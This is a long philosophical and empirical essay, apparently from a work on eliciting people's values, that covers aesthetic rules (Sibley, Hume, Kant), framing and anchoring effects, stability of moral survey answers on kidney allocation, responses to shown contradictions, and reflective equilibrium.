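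In "Aesthetic Concepts", Frank Sibley compares "delicate" with "square" and "intelligent". A figure is square if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, but it has an open list of relevant features, such as playing chess well or mastering facts quickly. Each of these can count only in favour, and someone who has enough of them is undeniably intelligent. No such list is enough to establish that something is delicate. If we are told that a vase is pale, gently curved and lightly mottled, we can still wonder whether it is delicate, because insipid vases have the same features. Similarly, a regular metre and rhyme can give one poem its power but make another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another.

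Suppose an elicitor collects yes-or-no verdicts on 20 poems and records whether each poem has strict rhyme, plain words and a memorable image. These three features sort the poems into at most eight types. If all poems of the same type must get the same verdict, at most 2⁸ = 256 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers are allowed. A rule like this is reasonable for patients once everyone agrees that no other characteristics matter, but if Sibley is right, it is never reasonable for poems, however many such features the elicitor records.

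Descriptions can rule out some aesthetic judgements, though. A painting of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground can't be garish, and someone who thinks it might be has probably misunderstood the word. Sibley also allows a few rare exceptions where a description is enough to establish an aesthetic judgement. A face with one rheumy eye, the other missing, a warty nose, a twisted mouth and a greenish pallor may have to be ugly.

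Sibley says that even if we had exact samples of every shade and curve, the same sample would help one work and harm another, so the problem is not that the rules of taste are too complicated to state. His argument excludes rules about single features, but not rules about whole arrangements. Supervenience supplies one such rule, that anything exactly like a delicate vase is also delicate, but it applies only to duplicates.

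Sibley also imagines a man without taste who works out rules from other people's verdicts and often says the right thing. When this man correctly calls a vase delicate, he is guessing, because he does not see its delicacy himself. A statistical model fitted to a reader's past ratings would be in a similar position, however well it predicted the next rating.

Which qualities a work has is a separate question from whether some qualities always make a work better. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that three always do: unity, complexity and intensity. On his view, increasing one without reducing the others always improves a work. That would give an elicitor a powerful test, because a poem with more unity than another, and equal complexity and intensity, would have to rank higher.

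Sibley rejected this in a later paper, "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics", which Jovanović (2015) examines in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*. He argued that the parts of a work affect one another, so we can't add up its merits, and more unity may make it worse. But he agreed with Beardsley that critics' reasons must be general in some sense. Certain properties have what he called an inherent polarity, meaning that they count for or against a work when taken by themselves. A critic can fault a novel for its stereotyped characters without further explanation, but a critic who praises a novel for them has to give one, perhaps that it is a satire. *Aesthetic Appraisal* defends a similar view, that balance usually counts in favour of a work and garishness against it unless something overrides them, while sadness counts neither way.

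Philosophers disagree about how much generality this leaves. Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, holds that Sibley was a particularist, someone who thinks a feature can be a merit in one setting and a defect in another. Kirwin (2011), in *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All*, replies that Sibley shared many particularist views but that the label is controversial. The dispute matters less for elicitation than it may seem to. Any merit can become a defect when combined with certain other features, so polarity alone can identify verdicts that need an explanation but can never show that a set of verdicts is wrong.

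### Judging for oneself

Immanuel Kant thought that taste has no rules. For Kant, a judgement that a rose is beautiful rests on a feeling of pleasure but also claims everyone's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls these two conditions subjectivity and universality. A person cannot meet them by reasoning that all roses of a certain class are beautiful, or by taking an expert's word. Kant gives the example of a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends disagree. In Kant's view, the poet should not give in to them, but he may change his mind of his own accord later, when practice has sharpened his judgement.

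The philosopher Richard Wollheim later named a related idea the "acquaintance principle": judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can hardly be passed from one person to another. But people sensibly choose films on a friend's recommendation, and a poet whose poem bores a hundred careful readers has some reason to doubt its merit. Defenders of the principle can accept that testimony may be good evidence that a film is excellent, and still hold that believing this on a friend's word is not yet judging the film.

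Jovanović raises a different objection to Kant, arguing that people who judge a work should be able to point to something in it that others can look for. They can deceive themselves about whether they have set their private associations aside, and nobody else can inspect their pleasure.

The acquaintance principle also bears on transitivity. Suppose a reader finds poem A better than B and B better than C, and the elicitor infers that A is better than C. Under the principle, this is only a prediction about the reader until she compares A with C herself. If she then finds C better, her judgements form a cycle that the principle can't resolve, because all three are first-hand.

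### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume proposes that the right readers can pick out the better poem if no rule can. He starts from two common opinions that conflict. One is that there is no disputing about taste, since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be mistaken. The other is that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. Hume accepts that beauty depends on feeling but denies that everyone's feelings have equal authority.

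A true judge, for Hume, has five marks:

- *Good sense*, to grasp how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.
- *Delicacy*, to notice small ingredients in a mixture.
- *Practice* in the art, including more than one reading of the work itself.
- *Comparison* with other works, without which people admire trivial beauties.
- *Freedom from prejudice*, including the ability to take up the point of view of the audience that the work was made for.

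In one passage of his essay, Hume says the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Friday (1998) points out in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste* that Hume also hints at other standards, such as rules of art and the test of time.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves that both men detected something real. Each also missed what the other noticed, which is a reason to want a joint verdict. But whether leather makes wine worse is still judged only by how the two men responded.

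Critics of Hume say he argues in a circle, because good works are those that true judges approve, and we seem to recognise true judges by their approval of good works. Wright had the same trouble describing a good judge of insensitivity. Hume saw the problem and answered that whether someone has good sense, delicacy and an open mind is a question of fact. We can check some of a true judge's qualities without knowing which elegies are good, for example by finding out how many elegies a critic has read, whether she is the poet's sister, and whether she notices that someone has altered a line. Comparison and delicacy are harder to check this way. Hume's judge must know the "superior beauties" to make comparisons, and Hume says we can best establish delicacy by appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed to admire. To break the circle, he needs some works whose merit we can establish without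 the judges, and he offers those that have lasted, such as Homer's poems, which pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London 2,000 years later.

Even true judges will not always agree. At 20 a man may love Ovid best, at 40 Horace and at 50 perhaps Tacitus, and Hume thinks it would be vain to argue him out of any of these preferences. Tastes also vary with temperament and with the customs of a country. When people disagree for these reasons and neither side is at fault, he says, we look in vain for a standard to reconcile them. So on his account, only some questions about taste have answers. Milton is better than Ogilby, but there may be no answer to whether Ovid is better than Horace. Hume still calls it an error to admire one kind of writing and condemn all the others, so he does not accept every judgement of taste.

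In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why, even if we could identify Hume's true judges, an ordinary reader should care that they prefer poems he doesn't enjoy. Levinson called this the real problem for Hume. The reader already enjoys other works, and changing his tastes would take effort. Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, works that have pleased people across many ages and cultures. Critics who respond fully to them have shown that they can tell which works are most rewarding, so their preferences among other works are good evidence of where the reader could find more rewarding experiences. This gives the reader a reason to try the critics' favourites, though a weaker one if he lacks the time or temperament to come to enjoy them. The argument also depends on masterpieces having lasted because they are good.

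### Does experience refine taste or only shift it?

Works might instead last because people keep seeing them. Psychologists have often found that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly, which they call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) looked for this effect in French Impressionist painting, using how often each picture appeared in books to estimate how often people had seen it. Adults tended to prefer the pictures that appeared more often, and their preferences were unrelated to whether they recognised a picture or how complex or typical it seemed. Children did not favour the more frequently reproduced pictures, which fits the idea that the adults had absorbed their preferences from their culture, though adults might also be better at seeing the merits that led publishers to choose those pictures. Cutting therefore also showed students some of the less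 familiar paintings repeatedly during a lecture course, and their preference for the famous ones weakened. The extra exposure must have caused this change, since the paintings' quality had stayed the same.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues tested whether people also come to like bad pictures more after seeing them repeatedly. The bad art was by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and landscapes, and the good art was landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to Big Think, the study used 57 students, 48 Kinkade paintings and 12 by Millais. The students saw some pictures once and others four or five times, then rated how much they liked them. A control group brought the total to over 100 students.

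The students liked the Kinkades less when they had seen them more often. Reports of the result for Millais differ. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the team, as saying that students liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, and that quality therefore "remains in the picture". In *Bad Art*, Meskin claims only that exposure to bad art may reduce liking for it.

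Hume would have predicted the fall in liking for Kinkade. He wrote of a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon palls. The fall is also evidence against the view that exposure always increases liking. But it doesn't show that the students had begun to detect badness. They may have disliked Kinkade from the start, and exposure may strengthen whatever attitude people begin with. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, report such an effect with images shown too briefly to notice consciously. Simple pictures might also become boring sooner than complex ones, whether or not they are worse. Because the experiment used only one painter on each side, it can't separate quality from the other differences between Kinkade and Millais.

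The way the team chose its bad art raises a further difficulty. They dropped another painter because his pictures grew on them, whereas by their criteria people should come to like bad pictures less. Dropping him may have been a sensible response to finding that the pictures were good after all. But if a picture stops counting as bad when it grows on people, no experiment could find that bad pictures grow on people.

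Both studies measured liking or preference, and a person can like a picture without judging it good. Neither study tested practice in Hume's sense, which involves attention, deliberation and comparison as well as repeated viewing. A better test of refinement would need independent evidence of discernment, like the key in the barrel that vindicated Hume's wine tasters. After repeated viewing, researchers could ask people to spot small alterations to a painting, or to say which part unbalances it, and see whether those who improved also changed their verdicts in the same direction. On the present evidence, exposure can shift liking without any gain in discernment, and the direction of the shift depends partly on the picture.

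### What an elicitor can ask for

An elicitor can still forbid plain contradictions, provided that both answers concern the same aspect of the same work at the same time. If a respondent rates the same poem differently under two titles, the elicitor can ask what changed, and should accept an answer such as "the second title changed the meaning of the last line". The elicitor can also fairly apply Sibley's negative conditions, mainly to check that respondents understand the words. If someone calls the pale bars garish, the elicitor should define "garish" before asking the next question.

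It would be unfair to penalise a respondent for praising strict rhyme in one poem and criticising it in another, or for treating a usual merit as a defect. The elicitor can ask her to point to the difference between the poems, but she may only be able to read the two passages aloud. The elicitor also shouldn't require aesthetic judgements to fit moral ones. Hume thought that a poem's approval of vicious conduct was a real deformity in it, but Harold (2011), in *Autonomism Reconsidered*, argues that a person makes no error by keeping her moral and aesthetic judgements apart unless she values bringing them together.

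Requiring transitivity is reasonable when a reader compares poems in a single respect, such as concision. If her judgements of which poem is better overall form a cycle, the elicitor can treat the cycle as a reason to ask again, as with patients. But forcing her to pick a winner is harder to justify than in the kidney survey, because a reader often has no need to rank two poems, and they may be on a par. The form should let her answer "neither". If two experienced readers disagree because one loves plainness and the other ornament, their disagreement is not evidence that either is mistaken.

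The elicitor can be stricter about the circumstances in which people answer. Respondents should read the poems themselves, more than once and without hurry, and should not know if a friend wrote one of them. They should also see the two poems equally often, since they may prefer or reject a poem only because they have seen it four times as often as the other.

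## How people's answers change with the asking and when contradictions are shown

Repeated exposure can change people's answers, and so can other incidental features of how a question is presented. Psychologists and economists have measured such effects for half a century, and some have also shown people the contradictions in their own answers to see what they would give up. Most of this work concerns gambles and consumer goods, and only a few experiments asked moral questions, so the lessons for moral questions are partly guesswork.

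### Pricing a bet and choosing it

Suppose a man can play one of two bets. The safe bet gives him a 90% chance of winning $10, and the long shot gives him a 10% chance of winning $90, so each pays $9 on average. When someone asks which he would rather play, he picks the safe bet. But when someone asks for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he says $8 for the safe bet and $15 for the long shot, which puts a higher value on the bet he didn't choose.

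In three experiments reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people often chose the safer of two bets but later put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The experiments differed in whether people named buying or selling prices, and in whether they played for real or earned an hourly wage. The economists Grether and Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion explained the result, but in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they reported that it persisted despite their attempts to eliminate it.

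Taken at face value, the man's preferences form a cycle. He prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot at $15, prefers $15 to $8, and values the safe bet at $8. But prices and choices may not measure the same thing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, devised a test to separate the two explanations and attributed only about one reversal in ten to intransitive preferences. Most reversals occurred because people set too high a price on the long shot.

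Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation was that someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and then adjusts it for the odds. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a later review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), calls this "anchoring and adjustment" and notes that people typically adjust too little. The man therefore names a higher price when he starts from $90 than when he starts from $10. Choosing between the bets doesn't require a dollar figure, so he has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight.

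It is hard to say which bet the man really preferred. If he had a preference beforehand, at least one of his two answers did not reflect it. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise this research in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that elicitation is itself an intervention, because people answer differently depending on whether they have to choose between, rate or price the options.

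People who construct their answers from steady concerns may give steady answers, just as a cook who makes soup from the same five ingredients every day makes roughly the same soup. Stable answers therefore don't refute the thesis that preferences are constructed. A changing answer doesn't prove it either, since it may be a poor measurement of a settled preference.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

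In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found reason to doubt that orderly answers show a person had a view before anyone asked. If they don't show this, the consistency conditions are less useful to an elicitor. The researchers showed 55 business students six products with an average price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 23 became $23, and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, under rules that made an honest figure the best strategy.

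The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Depending on the product, students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than the others. Yet the prices made sense relative to one another. More than 95% of the students would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

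In another experiment, 132 students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and said how much money they would want to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Before naming a figure, some had to say whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups persisted as the session went on.

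Orderly answers don't show that a value existed before the questioning. Each student's figures are orderly when taken alone, since they rise with the length of the noise and contain no cycles. But the same student would probably have given a different and equally orderly set of figures after a different opening question.

The students' answers were not entirely arbitrary, though, since they ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were, and presumably would have done so before the experiment. The anchor changed the rate at which they traded products or noise for money. Something similar could happen with kidneys. A respondent may be sure that a longer wait strengthens a patient's claim, and that a larger gain in years does too, but have no rate for trading one against the other. If the survey began by asking whether a year of waiting counts for as much as five years of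 life, the respondent might settle near that rate and apply it consistently to the next 50 pairs. This is a conjecture, but it concerns the comparisons for which a survey is most likely to be needed.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing an effect this large. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and gambles. Arbitrary anchors therefore probably matter less than the keyboard prices suggest. That makes the problem less urgent for an elicitor, who still can't infer from orderly answers that people held those values before being asked.

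### The same patients on another day

An elicitor can also repeat a question later, as Boerstler and colleagues did with their pairs of kidney patients. Their stability figure for the hard pairs, 86 to 88%, is the share of occasions on which a respondent gave their more frequent answer. That share can't be lower than 50%, and someone who tossed a coin on each of 20 occasions would score about 59% on average, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. A respondent who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on any two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

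Respondents don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On one hard pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The survey also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so they seem to have meant each answer when they gave it.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in two different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people on 73.4%. This small gap may understate how much more people resemble themselves than strangers. When the team simulated a respondent who applied one fixed rule without error, models of that respondent's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement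 between a person's sessions could come from fitting models to so few answers. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the models of different people used data from all of their sessions.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analysed answers that 404 people gave over three to five sessions. The patients in each pair differed in up to eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and number of dependent children. Respondents departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Random answers would have produced a rate of only about 34 to 38%, so the rate for the least stable pairs was more than half that expected from guessing.

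In the follow-up, many respondents, including most of the stable ones, relied more heavily on their most important characteristic as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or taking a short cut because they were tired. In the least stable group of 153 people, the weight given to each characteristic shifted considerably from session to session. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system meant to follow people's values should adopt changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. They concede that a record of choices doesn't distinguish the two, and they want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

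Asking people for reasons may produce a change in their answers as well as explain one. In the earlier interviews by Keswani and colleagues, giving reasons led some participants to change their minds. People can also produce reasons for opinions they never held.

### Order, wording and swapped answers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether professional philosophers are less swayed than other academics by how a question is presented. They gave both groups two well-known problems. In the trolley problem, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person or, in another version, by pushing a man into its path. In the second problem, participants chose between a health programme with a certain result and a riskier one, with the results described to some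 as lives saved and to others as deaths.

The order of the trolley cases and the wording of the health problem affected the philosophers' answers no less than those of the other academics. Requiring participants to pause and think about other versions of the case or other ways to describe it made no difference. Those who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue were no less affected.

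Specialists on the trolley problem already know both cases and the usual reasons, so they should show a smaller order effect if order matters only because an earlier case reminds people of something they had missed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. If order can change both a judgement and the principle that supports it, the agreement between them is weaker evidence for either.

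Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 volunteers a paper survey of moral opinions, some about general principles and some about current controversies. A conjuring trick with the paper reversed two of the statements after the volunteers had rated them, so that a mark of agreement now endorsed the opposite view. The experimenters then asked the volunteers to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

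The researchers call this choice blindness. The volunteers may have had moral opinions but trusted a mark in their own handwriting over their memory, or they may have preferred not to argue with the interviewer. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a fluent justification as evidence that the person already held the view. The effects can also last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people's political opinions were still closer to the false answers a week later.

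Some philosophers think this literature exaggerates how unstable moral intuitions are. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed the experiments on wording and order and estimated that about 80% of moral intuitions would have been the same under a different wording or order. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations*, argues that intuitions about philosophical cases vary remarkably little with people's background or circumstances. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar figures from repeated surveys by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of participants switched sides when they faced the same life-and-death dilemmas again.

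Both camps could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether 80% is good. The figure shows that people aren't answering at random, but it is an average over easy and hard questions, and the kidney studies suggest that people waver mainly on the hard ones. Someone eliciting values who wants help only with the close cases can expect a figure well below 80%.

### Arguing with people about an axiom

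If a person's answers conflict, someone can point this out and see how they respond. The classic example of such a conflict comes from decision theory. One ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets. In the first problem, option A pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. The second problem is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people choose A in the first problem and B in the second.

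The French economist Maurice Allais described this pattern, which violates an axiom of the American statistician Leonard Savage. According to Savage, people should ignore any tickets that pay the same under both options. Without tickets 12 to 100 the two problems are identical, so a person should choose A in both or B in both. When Allais put such problems to Savage in 1952, Savage violated his own axiom. After thinking it over, he changed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because certainty is worth something in itself.

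In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had 29 ordinary people make the choices for imaginary money, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and then choose again. Violating the axiom was the most common pattern even after the arguments. Because the sample was small and no real money was at stake, this was only weak evidence that Savage's change of mind was not typical.

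A larger repeat of the experiment, with 147 participants and smaller sums of real money, had a similar result. At first 60 people violated the axiom, and 32 of them (53%) changed their answers to follow it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had followed the axiom, 33 abandoned it after reading Allais's argument, including 31 (36% of the 87) who moved in the direction he recommended. That left 61 people violating it, one more than before. The initial violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, for which nobody has a good argument, but by the end 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

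If participants had just done what the experimenter's text recommended, about the same share should have switched after reading each argument. The difference between 53% and 36% suggests that people paid some attention to the content of the arguments. But we can't tell from it how many of those who switched in either direction were only being agreeable.

### Letting people choose which side gives way

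Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this problem by confronting people with their own principles instead of an expert's. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six axioms, including transitivity and the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let a rule make certain choices for them or make those choices themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them.

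About 85% of participants adopted each axiom. To check whether participants would adopt any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that chooses C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% adopted these.

Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to catch people violating the axioms. Adopting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had adopted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

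Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the lotteries they had chosen. Participants could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or change nothing, and any of their decisions might determine their pay. The table also includes an online version with 500 people, which tested only the independence axiom and its opposite.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
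|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposites of the axioms, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices 79% of the time. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, they changed their choices only 36% of the time, and otherwise they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. The percentages are shares of resolved conflicts, not of people, and the number of conflicts each participant faced ranged from none to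 22.

The result is much less clear for independence than for transitivity. Online participants treated conflicts with the independence axiom almost the same way as conflicts with its opposite. Nearly a third of the time, they changed their choices to fit the opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that noisy answers from less attentive participants may explain this, but then noise could also explain many of the changes in favour of the independence axiom.

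Participants who scored lower on a test of whether they would stop and check a tempting wrong answer were also more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, which is not quite what we would expect if revision came from insight. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the axiom in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Participants who brought their choices into line with the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. This looks rather like deference, but people may sensibly lean on a rule when they find a choice difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make.

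People left over a third of the laboratory conflicts unchanged, in some cases perhaps because they were tired. They left 31% of their first conflicts unchanged and 40% of their last. That difference could be chance, but in a version that charged $1 for turning down a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. In other cases, people may have wanted to follow the rule in general but make an exception.

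### When the principle gives way

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, ran two experiments on the moral principle that, roughly, we should do whatever saves the most lives. Most participants agreed with it strongly. They then considered a case in which following the principle means doing something that almost everyone rejects, like the textbook case of a surgeon who could save several patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. After judging that this would be wrong, participants agreed with the principle less, and their agreement was still lower several hours later.

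Here people revised the principle and kept the particular judgement, whereas in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory they usually did the reverse. The difference probably has less to do with morality than with how sure people were. Few of us have firm feelings about whether a 20% chance of $10 beats a 40% chance of $6, while most of us are certain that the surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy person. People could also easily keep most of the moral principle by adding an exception. The experiment measured how strongly they agreed with the principle, so a lower rating may mean they thought it usually held, rather than always.

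The choice of example is therefore likely to matter when an elicitor points out contradictions to try to improve people's answers. A vivid counterexample may reduce support for a principle when a duller one would not. Starting with cases in which the principle looks good might leave the same respondents more supportive of it.

### Telling correction from compliance

People who change an answer after seeing a contradiction may have corrected a mistake, done what they thought the experimenter wanted, or changed their minds for no particular reason. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two designs, one in which people endorse an axiom before they see that their own choices conflict with it, and one that shows them the conflict directly. It remarks that both involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". The two designs have produced different results for Savage's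 axiom and related axioms.

A better experiment would include a group that sees its earlier answers again and can change them, but isn't told about any contradiction. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out a related check, in which people could revise choices that were already consistent, because they thought the extra questions would tire participants. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how many conflicts would disappear through ordinary wavering, and the number may not be small. Suppose a conflict involves two choices, and a person has a 15% chance of reversing each on a second look. Exactly one will change about 26% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), which removes the conflict even though the person hasn't corrected anything. The 15% comes from the kidney surveys and is probably too high for people who can see their earlier choices, but even half that rate would remove about 14% of conflicts.

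Other groups should see the contradiction together with an argument for the principle, an argument for the particular judgement, or both. Compliant people will follow whichever argument they are given, while people who are correcting a mistake should tend to reach the same answer whichever argument they read. Opposite rules like Nielsen and Rehbeck's also help, since anyone who changes their choices to fit an absurd rule is probably not correcting a mistake. The experimenter should also check that people understand the rule, because someone who misunderstands the contradiction can't correct it or knowingly accept it.

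The best evidence would come from later testing people on new cases with the same structure, presented by a different interviewer who doesn't mention the axiom. Someone who has accepted Savage's argument should apply it to an unfamiliar set of tickets, whereas someone who agreed out of politeness has no reason to. A lasting change in the original answer isn't enough, because the shifts that Strandberg and colleagues produced by deception lasted a week, while the revisions that Horne and colleagues observed lasted hours. Failure on the new cases would be harder to interpret, because people may accept a principle but not notice that it applies.

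A respondent who passes all these tests has corrected her answers by her own standards, but this doesn't show that they are right. Nor is it always a failure to leave a contradiction in place. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat the wish to be consistent as a preference about one's other preferences, and they hold that a weak preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong one about the question at hand. A committee member who understands that her two verdicts conflict, but is much surer of both than of the principle that links them, has a reason to keep the verdicts and go on looking for a better principle.

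## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In the method of reflective equilibrium, a committee member whose judgements conflict with a principle she accepts changes whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until her judgements and principles agree. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, but it began as an answer to a question about logic.

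### From logic to justice

We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows valid rules. Nelson Goodman argued in "The New Riddle of Induction" (1955) that the rules are valid because they fit the particular inferences people make and accept. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous, and held that agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs. He thought the same was true of predictions from past experience.

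Goodman compared this with defining a word. Someone who defines "tree" tries to cover the things people call trees and leave out the things they refuse to call trees. People can use the definition to decide cases that usage has left open. They may even depart from usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. So people can extend their settled verdicts to unsettled cases without supposing that those cases already had answers.

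Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposed that principles of justice are those that people would choose in a fair imaginary contract, but he was prepared to revise the terms of the contract if the principles clashed with considered judgements. As Norman Daniels explains in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the method, the contract therefore has to be in equilibrium with our other beliefs about justice. Daniels developed the method further, and in *Justice and Justification* (1996) he hoped that it would make choosing between moral theories easier and might resolve some old worries about objectivity.

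In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), Carl Knight defends starting from judgements. He argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement of some kind.

### A rule for kidneys

Daniels illustrates the method with the question of whether doctors may ration treatment by age, which we can adapt to kidneys. Suppose Ruth is helping to write an allocation rule and wants to know whether a patient's age should count. She starts with four judgements:

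- A patient's race should never count.
- Age shouldn't count either, because it is a morally irrelevant trait, like race.
- If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have waited equally long, the 20-year-old should get the kidney.
- Patients over 70 deserve extra priority.

Ruth first filters these judgements. She formed the last one on the day her 74-year-old father joined the waiting list, when she was upset and had a stake in the answer, so she sets it aside. She keeps the other three, although they don't fit together well.

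She then looks for a principle to explain them and tries "traits that people didn't choose should never affect who gets an organ". This accounts for her judgements about race and about age in general. But nobody chooses their blood group, and a kidney from an incompatible donor is likely to fail. She amends the principle to allow for traits that affect whether the transplant will work. The amended principle still conflicts with her verdict on the 20-year-old, assuming the operation would go equally well for both patients.

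Ruth can now give up either the verdict or the principle. She tries replacing the principle with "the kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years from it". This favours the 20-year-old. But if one racial group has a shorter life expectancy than another, the new principle would also push members of that group down the list. Ruth is surer that this would be wrong than she is of anything else, so she drops it.

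A colleague then gives her Daniels's argument. Everyone ages, but people don't change race. If a rule that favours the young is in force throughout people's lives, it favours each person when young and disfavours them when old, so it creates no inequality between people, whereas a racial rule does. Ruth is persuaded, and gives up her belief that age is like race. Daniels calls this kind of change a moral surprise. Her principle now permits a rule to use an unchosen trait if the trait affects whether the transplant will work, or if the rule treats everyone alike over a whole life.

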